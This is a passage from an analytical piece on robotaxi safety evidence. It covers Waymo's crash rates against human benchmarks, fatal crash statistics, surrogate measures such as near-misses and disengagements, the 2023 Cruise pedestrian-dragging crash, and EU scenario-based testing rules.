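| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | 68 to 89% lower |

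The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own 82 percent, though the underlying rates are quite different. Waymo counts every alleged injury, which gives it 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and raises the human rate to 3.77 to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues exclude slight injuries and use the human rate as the police recorded it. Both of their rates are about 2.5 times lower than Waymo's, so the ratio barely changes. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their close agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

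The results for individual cities agree less well. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher according to the preprint, or 4 percent according to the press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

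The reduction in San Francisco is harder to estimate. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, based on a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, its benchmark falls to about 4.6, which is still more than three times higher. Part of the gap must come from geography, since the institute's figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues add that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error. Even if the lower benchmark is used, and raised from 1.27 to 1.87 to allow for unreported injuries, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 64 percent lower. Because the size of the reduction in a single city depends heavily on the benchmark, the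 90 percent figure deserves less trust than the combined figure.

The institute's analysis was independent, but its data were only partly independent. The crash data came from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, the figures for human drivers came from state and federal agencies, and Waymo supplied its own mileage.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In work that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76 percent less frequent and there were no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it reports that property damage claims were 88 percent less frequent and bodily injury claims 92 percent less frequent. These are liability claims, brought by people who blame the other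 driver, so they come closer to measuring fault than a count of all crashes.

Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment than the average car on the road, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The newer human-driven cars did slightly better than average, but this difference was much smaller than Waymo's advantage.

### Who hits whom

Waymo counts every crash in which something touches its car, moving or stopped, regardless of fault. Its advantage over human drivers is largest where the car controls the outcome. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with 72 expected. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these make up nearly half of all its injury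 crashes.

In most of these crashes, someone else drove into the Waymo. A reviewer for Understanding AI read 78 reports of crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, 24 times while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, vehicles hit a stopped Waymo from other directions, and in 12 someone crashed into a moving one. Two crashes, including the one on US 101, involved no contact with the Waymo.

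In the remaining four crashes, the blame was mixed or unclear. In one, in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, faster than a person could have. But it was the school's drop-off time, and a more cautious driver might have been going slower. In Scottsdale a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, found that in three of 45 serious crashes a passenger had opened a door into someone's path. The reviewers relied on Waymo's own accounts, which is a reason to be cautious about assigning blame.

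Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 percent less often. The 40 percent figure is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. If a cautious car provokes other drivers into hitting it, the effect is too small to show in these data.

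### Deaths

Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes but no separate result for its own fleet. It says that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference, and that it reports an outcome once a calculation of statistical power suggests that it could detect one. Until then, it counts deaths under "serious injury or worse." Counting deaths and serious injuries together guards against a misleading result, since a fleet could have fewer serious injuries only because more people died in its crashes.

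RAND's figures show why the company is cautious. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 2.96 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the company would narrowly fail to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death, about 4 million more.

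Waymo's record is not perfect. Its cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, two of them within the 271.3 million miles.

Humanoid Liability, a website on legal responsibility for robots, describes a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, as the first fatal crash involving a fully automated car with nobody inside. The date comes from *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm.

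The second happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, on September 14, 2025, and involved an empty Waymo. According to the account sent to federal regulators, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle struck its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, and a passenger car in the next lane then became involved. Boing Boing (2025), citing local reporting, says that the car ran over the rider and its driver fled.

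In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026) writes in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was not at fault. The death occurred after the June cut-off and outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

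Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, even if its own car did not cause it. That rule will probably apply to a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles that critically injured a woman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) relays Waymo's account that a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved across the road into a Waymo. The Tempe death is presumably the one serious crash Waymo reports for Phoenix, and the San Francisco death is presumably one of the two it reports for that city. If so, two of these three serious crashes were fatal. Among human drivers, nearer one in ten serious crashes is fatal, so nobody can safely estimate Waymo's deaths by scaling down its injuries.

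Comparing two deaths with the 2.96 expected would be inconclusive, but 2.96 is the wrong benchmark. It counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it covers the whole country, including freeways. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion surface-street miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 percent of the time.

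On the better benchmark, Waymo's fatal crash record points toward greater safety but falls just short of significance. With no further fatal crash in the five areas, it would become significant at about 286 million miles, which Waymo would reach within a month of the end of June at its current pace. That result would be fragile, because a single additional death would undo it, news reports may have missed a death, and the human rate is not weighted for the neighborhoods where Waymo drives. Checking again after every release also raises the chance of eventually passing by luck. A more reliable test, with an 80 percent chance of success if Waymo's true rate is half the human one, allows 12 fatal crashes over about 880 million miles. Waymo would need roughly three more years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week.

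### Old cars, drunk drivers and empty seats

Critics have several reasons to doubt that these comparisons are fair.

Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation, since much of the data comes from Waymo. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, and it publishes the identifiers of those it counts, so outsiders can check them against NHTSA's records. A company can still report a crash incompletely. In 2023 another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise for failing to report that crash fully.

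The mileage is harder to verify, because Waymo discloses it voluntarily rather than under a federal rule. But the institute's 68 percent reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles in the period instead of 50 million.

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers as well as old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with average drivers and with good drivers as legitimate but different questions. Under the extreme assumption that half of the 58 expected serious crashes involved impaired drivers or old cars, removing those crashes but none of the miles would lower the benchmark to 29. Waymo's three crashes would still be 90 percent fewer.

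**Empty cars.** Robotaxis carry no one between fares, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had no occupants, and that 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, about 29 crashes instead of 21 would have had a reported or unknown injury, and the institute's 81 percent reduction in injuries would shrink to about 74 percent. Waymo points to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat and show just as large a reduction. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

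Waymo's cars drive on mapped urban streets in five warm areas with little snow. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whose comment Waymo published with its spring results, finds the conclusions stronger because they hold from one city to the next, but those cities are similar. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's sample happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from slower roads. Waymo's totals also combine every version of its software, so they describe an average of past cars.

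Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that streets in Waymo's cities have not become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. (Streetsblog reports a 2.6 percent increase in injuries, but these counts differ by 0.4 percent.) Citywide totals are too coarse to show whether Waymo's cars make streets safer. From the start of 2025 to June 2026, Waymo drove about 66 million miles in the Bay Area, less than half a percent of the region's driving on surface streets. Its share within the city is larger, but chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 2,900 by about 54. Robotaxis also prevent no injuries if their trips replace walking or bus rides instead of human driving.

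### Other operators

No comparable result exists for any other company, because the others publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation by Cruise, which stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, and attributed 10 to Zoox, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas. They could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

Tesla, which operates robotaxis in Austin, reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review in spring 2026. Understanding AI says that Tesla redacts almost everything important in its reports. The distance the robotaxis drove is unknown, so the absence of reported injuries can't be interpreted. May Mobility runs small services in several cities and is similarly hard to assess.

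Waymo's results also do not carry over to these companies. Cruise and Waymo both operated driverless cars in San Francisco under the same federal reporting rules, and Cruise's program ended after one crash that no one could have predicted from Waymo's statistics. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Waymo's cars in the places they studied, and ask NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month, location and whether a person was supervising.

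## Near-misses and minor crashes as evidence about fatal ones

RAND's distances are so long partly because the calculation counts only the harm itself. A fleet that drives 10 million miles without killing anyone still produces data on scraped bumpers, hard braking and operator takeovers. A surrogate event is a frequent, milder event that evaluators use as evidence about a rare, severe one. If a good surrogate exists, they can learn about the risk of death without waiting for deaths to occur.

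### The link between the mild event and the severe one

The reasoning depends on one multiplication:

rate of deaths = rate of surrogate events × chance that a surrogate event is fatal

Test driving measures the rate of near-misses and minor crashes fairly quickly. Estimating the fatal crash rate from it also requires the number of fatal crashes per minor event, which must be known, stable and correct for the system under test. A figure taken from human drivers is good enough only if there is reason to think it also holds for the machine.

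ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle has broken, uses a longer version of this formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains it for automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason, causing a rear-end collision. An unneeded braking does harm only if another car is following closely, its driver fails to avoid the collision and the collision is severe enough to count. Suppose the chances are 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, so that one unneeded braking in 100 does harm. A regulator who tolerates one such collision per 100 million miles can then tolerate one unneeded braking per million miles. The test distance needed for 95 percent confidence falls from 300 million miles without such a collision to 3 million miles without an unneeded braking.

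The saving is only as reliable as those three probabilities. If the system brakes without cause mainly in dense traffic, a car may be close behind half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and the system will cause five times as many collisions as the calculation predicts. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning by Putze and colleagues that the probabilities can depend on the system, especially one that drives continuously and so influences which situations it gets into. Multiplying estimates also compounds their uncertainty. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence in the product of two factors estimated from data can estimate each at 97.5 percent confidence.

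### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The simplest surrogate for a fatal crash is any crash. Bishop (2016), chief scientist at the British safety consultancy Adelard, suggested using it in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, which he posted to a mailing list for safety engineers within days of RAND's report. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that about 1 million miles would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's formula gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and about 0.8 million with its allowance for unreported ones, so his estimate is reasonable.

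His argument is strongest for people inside the car. Whether a crash injures them depends largely on how abruptly the car changes speed, and that relationship is the same whether a person or a computer was driving. The argument is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no airbags and whose injuries depend much more on how fast the car was going when it hit them.

To estimate a death rate from crashes, an evaluator also needs a severity ratio, the share of milder events that turn out to be severe. American drivers have about 175 reported crashes for each death. After 1.6 million miles without a crash, the upper limit on a fleet's crash rate is 1.9 per million miles. Dividing by 175 gives an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which equals the human rate. If the fleet's crashes were three times as likely to be fatal, the limit would be 3.3.

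Showing with 95 percent confidence that no more than one in 175 of a fleet's crashes is fatal takes about 520 crashes without a death. A fleet that crashes as often as human drivers would have to drive 275 million miles to have that many, the same distance RAND calculated for a test that counts deaths directly. Counting crashes therefore saves miles only if the ratio of fatal crashes to all crashes comes from another source, such as crash tests, injury records or experience with similar machines.

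Waymo's record shows that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can change when a computer drives. One in 61 of its injury crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with one in 18 in its human benchmark. At the human ratio, Waymo would have had about 10 serious crashes instead of 3, and chance alone would produce three or fewer less than 1 percent of the time. The difference is probably partly because so many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be milder than collisions at intersections.

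Here the human ratio was too pessimistic, but it could also be too optimistic. A car might be excellent at avoiding scrapes in parking lots but occasionally fail to recognize a stationary truck at highway speed. If it had 80 percent fewer crashes than human drivers but each was 10 times as likely to kill, it would cause twice as many deaths, though its crash record would look very good until those deaths occurred.

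Minor crashes are also hard to count consistently. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, a summary of research on ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, gives a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles, of which only 11.8 carried what Cruise considered a meaningful risk of injury. The researchers tracked 5.6 million miles with two sets of instrumented cars, and the two methods disagreed about the number of minor crashes but not about the more serious ones. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported crashes up to March 2026 changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour, so the total depends heavily on whether these contacts count. A surrogate should therefore be severe enough that everyone counts it the same way, but more severe events are rarer, so using them saves less testing.

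### Extrapolating from close calls

Near-misses are more common than crashes, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a 2026 review of traffic safety measures, notes that counting them is not enough to estimate how often one will end in a crash. The review describes extreme value theory as a way to estimate this. This branch of statistics uses the largest values in a data set to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, gives the example of a sea wall. Engineers may have only 10 years of sea levels but need to know how high the water will reach over 100 years.

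For driving, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a number that measures how close the car is to a collision at each moment. The brake threat number, for example, is the braking needed to avoid the vehicle ahead divided by the hardest braking available. At 1, braking alone can no longer prevent a collision.
2. Divide the driving into blocks of equal length and record the highest value in each.
3. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to those maxima. Under fairly broad conditions, the maxima of large blocks approximately follow this distribution, much as averages of large samples follow the normal curve.
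4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a block's maximum passes the point of collision. One divided by that chance is the expected number of blocks between collisions.

The fitted distribution gives the probability that a block's maximum stays below x as

F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ locates the typical maximum, σ measures the spread, and ξ sets the shape of the tail, or how quickly larger values become rare. To see how much depends on ξ, suppose a fleet's driving is divided into 1,000-mile blocks, with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05. The hardest braking needed in a typical block is then about a third of what is available, and the chance of a collision per block is 1 − F(1).

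| Shape of the tail, ξ | Expected distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | infinite, because the brake threat number can never exceed 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 billion miles |
| 0.05 | 41 million miles |
| 0.1 | 6.3 million miles |

The four curves are similar over the range that contains most of the data. With 100 blocks, or 100,000 miles, the 95 percent margin of error on ξ is about ±0.13, so the same data could be compatible with every row of the table. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of blocks, so halving it takes four times as much driving.

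A common alternative, which wastes less data, is to use every event above a threshold instead of one maximum per block. Åsljung explains that the threshold is hard to choose because ordinary driving distorts the fit if it is too low, and too few events remain if it is too high.

Åsljung and his colleagues tested the method on 250,000 kilometers (about 155,000 miles) driven by people. At American rates, drivers would average only about half a police-reported crash over that distance, so counting crashes would have told the researchers almost nothing. They instead estimated how often rear-end collisions would occur and compared their estimates with crash statistics. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* calls the estimates reasonable in its abstract. But two ways of fitting the model led to different conclusions. When the researchers fitted it only to the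 few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than the average person.

Åsljung explains the discrepancy by noting that the drivers were trained test drivers, which is plausible. But a wrong fit would produce the same discrepancy as unusually careful drivers, and nobody independently measured how safe these drivers were, so the size of the method's error remains unknown.

In an earlier comparison in the thesis, on part of the same field test, measures of when a collision becomes unavoidable gave much more credible estimates than measures tied to the collision itself, such as the time remaining before impact. Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach very promising because it needed far fewer miles than a conventional test, but they found no established rule for choosing the measure.

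Even a well-fitted curve is reliable only if a crash is a more extreme version of the close calls in the data. That may be true for a driver who follows too closely, but it fails when the crash has a different cause. If a car's sensors do not detect an object, a brake threat number calculated from those sensors stays at zero until the impact, and the car records no near-miss. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the final report of the same project, lists sensor errors among the matters still to investigate. The project's studies also covered only rear-end collisions and human drivers, and according to the report, the method still has to be shown to work for automated vehicles.

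*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies extreme value analysis to brake threat numbers from Volvo's field tests and estimates the average time between failures. This brings researchers closer to a real check of the method, which would compare an estimate made in advance with the crashes that the same automated fleet went on to have.

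The method may be more useful as an alarm. Åsljung's later doctoral thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposes monitoring close calls in a fleet already on the road. In a fictional development case, this exposed the public to an unsafe release far less than waiting for collisions did. A sudden rise in close calls is reason enough to investigate, even without an accurate forecast of deaths.

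### Takeovers by a human supervisor

Another frequent event in supervised testing is the human operator taking control of the car. California calls these takeovers disengagements and requires companies to report them every year. The state's definition, as quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covers failures of the technology and cases in which safe operation requires the test driver to take over immediately. The reports for the year to November 2023 cover 5.8 million miles driven with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024).

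The number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Suppose a car would crash once every 50,000 miles if nobody intervened. A nervous operator who takes over every 500 miles records 100 takeovers for each crash that would have happened, while a relaxed one who takes over every 10,000 miles records 5. The relaxed operator's takeover rate is 20 times lower, although the car is the same and probably in more danger. Operators may also relax as they get used to a system, so the rate can fall without any improvement in the software.

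*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an analysis of California reports up to 2019 in which automatic takeovers, triggered by the system itself, became rarer as companies gained experience. Manual takeovers stayed frequent, which the analysts attributed to a continuing lack of trust in the technology. It is impossible to tell from the takeover counts alone whether the operators were too cautious or right to intervene.

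*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports do not record road types, that the technology changes even within a year, and that a company may alter the threshold at which its system hands over control. Full access to a company's own test data would solve some of these problems, but engineers would still have to reconstruct what would have happened without the takeover, usually in simulation.

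Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning a test program but not for supporting safety claims. One reason for caution is that most takeovers concern common, mild problems. Fixing those makes the count fall quickly, even if the rare faults that could kill someone remain.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

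Cruise published *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* on September 27, 2023, five days before the crash that ended its driverless program. The company claimed that its driverless cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers and 74 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. These figures refined earlier ones for its first million driverless miles, so the 74 percent implies about 3 such crashes, compared with nearly 12 for the human drivers.

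In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at 21.7 miles per hour. She came off the Nissan into the robotaxi's lane about 0.8 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the robotaxi did not send a braking command for another half second and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and then it stopped.

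One-twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with her legs visible in one of its cameras. It stopped early because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

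A near-miss measure would have been a poor guide to this harm, because it tracks how close a vehicle comes to a collision and the dragging happened after contact. A severity ratio from human crashes would also have missed it, because that ratio reflects how people behave after an impact. The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. In this case, the chance of a collision becoming severe depended on software that had no human equivalent.

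Supervised test miles could easily have hidden the fault too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that a safety driver in the car, or a rule requiring remote confirmation before the car moved again after hitting a pedestrian, could have prevented the dragging. But if a safety driver had kept the car still, the engineers would not have seen what the software would do by itself.

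In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, Cruise estimated from old driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by early September 2023, according to Guinness World Records' *Greatest aggregate distance driven by an autonomous vehicle fleet*. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent. A 95 percent chance of encountering one in testing would have required 30 million to 300 million driverless miles.

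The fault also added little risk compared with the total from human drivers. Waymo puts the human rate of serious crashes in San Francisco at 0.44 per million miles. Even if every recurrence of the fault had caused a serious injury, it would have added only 2 to 23 percent of that rate, so a fleet with the fault could still have been safer than human drivers overall. Once its engineers knew what to look for, Cruise fixed the fault in weeks with a software update that keeps the car stationary in such a crash.

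## Scenario-based testing and what approval rules accept

Scenario-based testing is meant to find faults like Cruise's before anyone is hurt. Testers list the situations that a driverless car must handle and put the car through each one, in simulation or on a track. They can test in an afternoon a situation that ordinary driving produces once in a million miles. But these tests aren't a sample of ordinary driving, so testers can't convert the number of failures directly into a failure rate the way RAND did.

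### From a description in words to exact speeds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines a scenario as a sequence or combination of situations used to assess safety requirements. Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead."
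- A logical scenario names the quantities that matter and gives each a range. The automated car might be closing on the other at 10 to 60 kilometers per hour, with a gap of 2 to 60 meters between them.
- A concrete scenario fixes a value for each quantity, such as 40 kilometers per hour and 15 meters.

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and every logical scenario contains an unlimited number of them. The regulation requires manufacturers to support their parameter ranges with evidence, such as crash research and recorded driving, and to look beyond values already in databases. The scenarios must cover ordinary driving, emergencies and failures of the vehicle's own parts.

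Manufacturers build their lists of test scenarios from several sources. Recorded traffic shows which situations recur and how often. Crash records show which situations hurt people, but nearly all of them involve human drivers, so they reveal little about mistakes that only a machine would make. Experts can reason from a hazard back to the events that might cause it, or from a faulty part forward to its effects. A computer can also search for failures by varying speeds and gaps in simulation and concentrating on the runs that come closest to a collision. This finds faults quickly but does not show how often real traffic would trigger them. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, also lists developers' own experience as a source, and explains that most of this testing has to happen in simulation because regulators could not feasibly write a track test for every combination of driving system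 and operating conditions, and would have to keep updating the tests.

ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, gives guidance on organizing such an evaluation for automated driving on limited-access highways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe it as a scenario-based framework for hazards that arise without a breakdown, which ISO 21448 covers. The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from what the sensors can perceive, what other traffic does, or how well the vehicle can be controlled, for instance on a slippery road. It sets no failure rate that a car must meet.

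### A car cutting in ahead

Suppose an automated car is traveling faster than a car in the next lane, which moves into its path and keeps a constant speed. Two quantities largely decide whether the automated car can avoid a collision by braking: the closing speed *v* and the gap at that moment. The car first covers some of the gap before it starts to brake, during a reaction time ρ. Its brakes then take a time τ to reach full force, which costs about as much distance as τ/2 at the original closing speed. Finally, it needs a distance of v²/(2β) to lose the closing speed at full braking β. Adding these distances and dividing by *v* gives the shortest time to collision at which braking can still succeed:

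v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The European Commission's regulation requires an automated car to avoid the collision whenever the time to collision is longer than this threshold. For ordinary cars it sets β at 6 meters per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. The time to collision is measured when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimeters into the lane, and the rule applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

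A reaction time of 0.1 seconds is much shorter than a person's. For comparison, the last column below assumes the same braking by a careful driver who takes one second to begin.

| Closing speed | Shortest gap at which the EU rule requires the car to avoid a collision | Shortest gap at which the careful driver avoids one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h (12 mph) | 4 meters | 9 meters |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 13 meters | 23 meters |
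| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 27 meters | 42 meters |

At a closing speed of 60 kilometers per hour, the careful driver and the automated car should both avoid a collision if the gap is more than 42 meters. Between 27 and 42 meters, the rule requires the automated car to avoid collisions that this driver could not, and below 27 meters it accepts that a collision may happen. A driver who sees the other car drifting over and brakes early would do better than the table shows. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the regulation assumes much gentler braking, which raises the 27-meter threshold to about 60 meters.

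Testing a car on this scenario requires choosing particular speeds and gaps. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), starting from 11,701 cut-ins in recorded traffic. They calculated how hard the following car would have to brake to avoid a collision in each possible case, then defined five levels of risk by comparing that with how hard people brake in such situations. They discarded trivial cases, which hardly any car would fail, and infeasible ones, which require more than any human driver in the data managed. They spread 36 test cases over the remaining range, placing them closer together where the required braking was harder, and ran each one three times.

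In simulated tests of these cut-ins and 13 other skills, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed only 6 of the 14 skills. It had no collisions in the 108 cut-in runs, but when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs.

These results show why developers value scenario tests. It took 99 runs to expose the pedestrian fault, nobody was in danger, and the developers can rerun the same cases after every software change. They can't repeat a pedestrian's crossing exactly in a test drive. Scenario tests can also show how a car passes a scenario. Autoware overreacted to the cut-in in 81 percent of runs, and Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end collisions, the most common type of injury crash in Waymo's record.

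### What a perfect score proves

A car that passes every scenario has shown that it can handle the cases on the list. The claim that it will crash less than once in a given number of miles needs more information:

crash rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + f_u c_u

Here *f* is how many times per mile the car meets a given kind of situation, and *c* is the chance that it crashes in that situation. The final term covers every kind of situation missing from the list, and its value is unknown. Scenario tests provide evidence about *c* for the listed kinds, but *f* has to come from traffic data.

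Suppose a car gets through 1,000 cut-ins, drawn at random from those that occur in traffic, without a collision. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance of crashing in a cut-in is 3.0 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 percent. If the car meets a cut-in every 10 miles, that limit allows up to 300 cut-in crashes per million miles. The average human-driven car is in about 3.3 recorded crashes of all kinds over that distance. To bring the limit down to 3.3, the car would have to get through about 91,000 random cut-ins without a collision, which is possible in a simulator but not on a test track. Even then, there would be no allowance for any other kind of crash.

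Even this calculation does not work for the 36 cases in the Autoware test, because they were deliberately hard. To estimate a crash rate from hard cases, testers must weight each result to reflect how often such cases occur in traffic.

The frequencies also depend partly on the car. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will meet more cut-ins, but a scenario that begins when the other car starts to move over cannot show this. Excluding infeasible cases similarly hides how often a car gets into positions from which no driver could escape, so the test gives no credit to a very cautious car that might never get into them.

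### Measuring what the list leaves out

Coverage is the extent to which a test set represents the situations a car will meet. One measure is how much of the operational design domain the scenarios include, such as its types of road, weather and road user. Another is the share of recorded crashes that are of the types tested. The 14 skills in the Autoware test correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

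Liu and colleagues calculate how many cases of a scenario a car must pass for 95 percent confidence that it has the skill being tested. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that the range of similar cases shrinks as the case gets harder. The result depends on this assumption, which may be a poor one for software trained on data. In unprotected left turns, Autoware collided in 7 of 273 runs, so ten runs picked at random would have included no collision about three times in four. Running a case three times does not reliably catch occasional failures either, since a car that collides in one run out of ten has a 73 percent chance of completing all three without a collision.

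Nobody can list the situations that nobody has thought of, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method in connection with wartime codebreaking. Suppose engineers record *n* interactions between a car and other road users and sort them into types. Let N₁ be the number of types that they have seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next interaction will be of a new type is

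N₁ / n

If type *i* makes up a fraction pᵢ of all interactions, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* interactions is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all types gives the expected value of N₁, the number of types seen exactly once. The chance that the last of the *n* interactions is the first of its type is the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because type *i* must be absent from the first n − 1 and then appear. The first sum is *n* times the second, so N₁ divided by *n* estimates the chance of meeting a new type. A driver who keeps meeting new types has probably not seen most of them.

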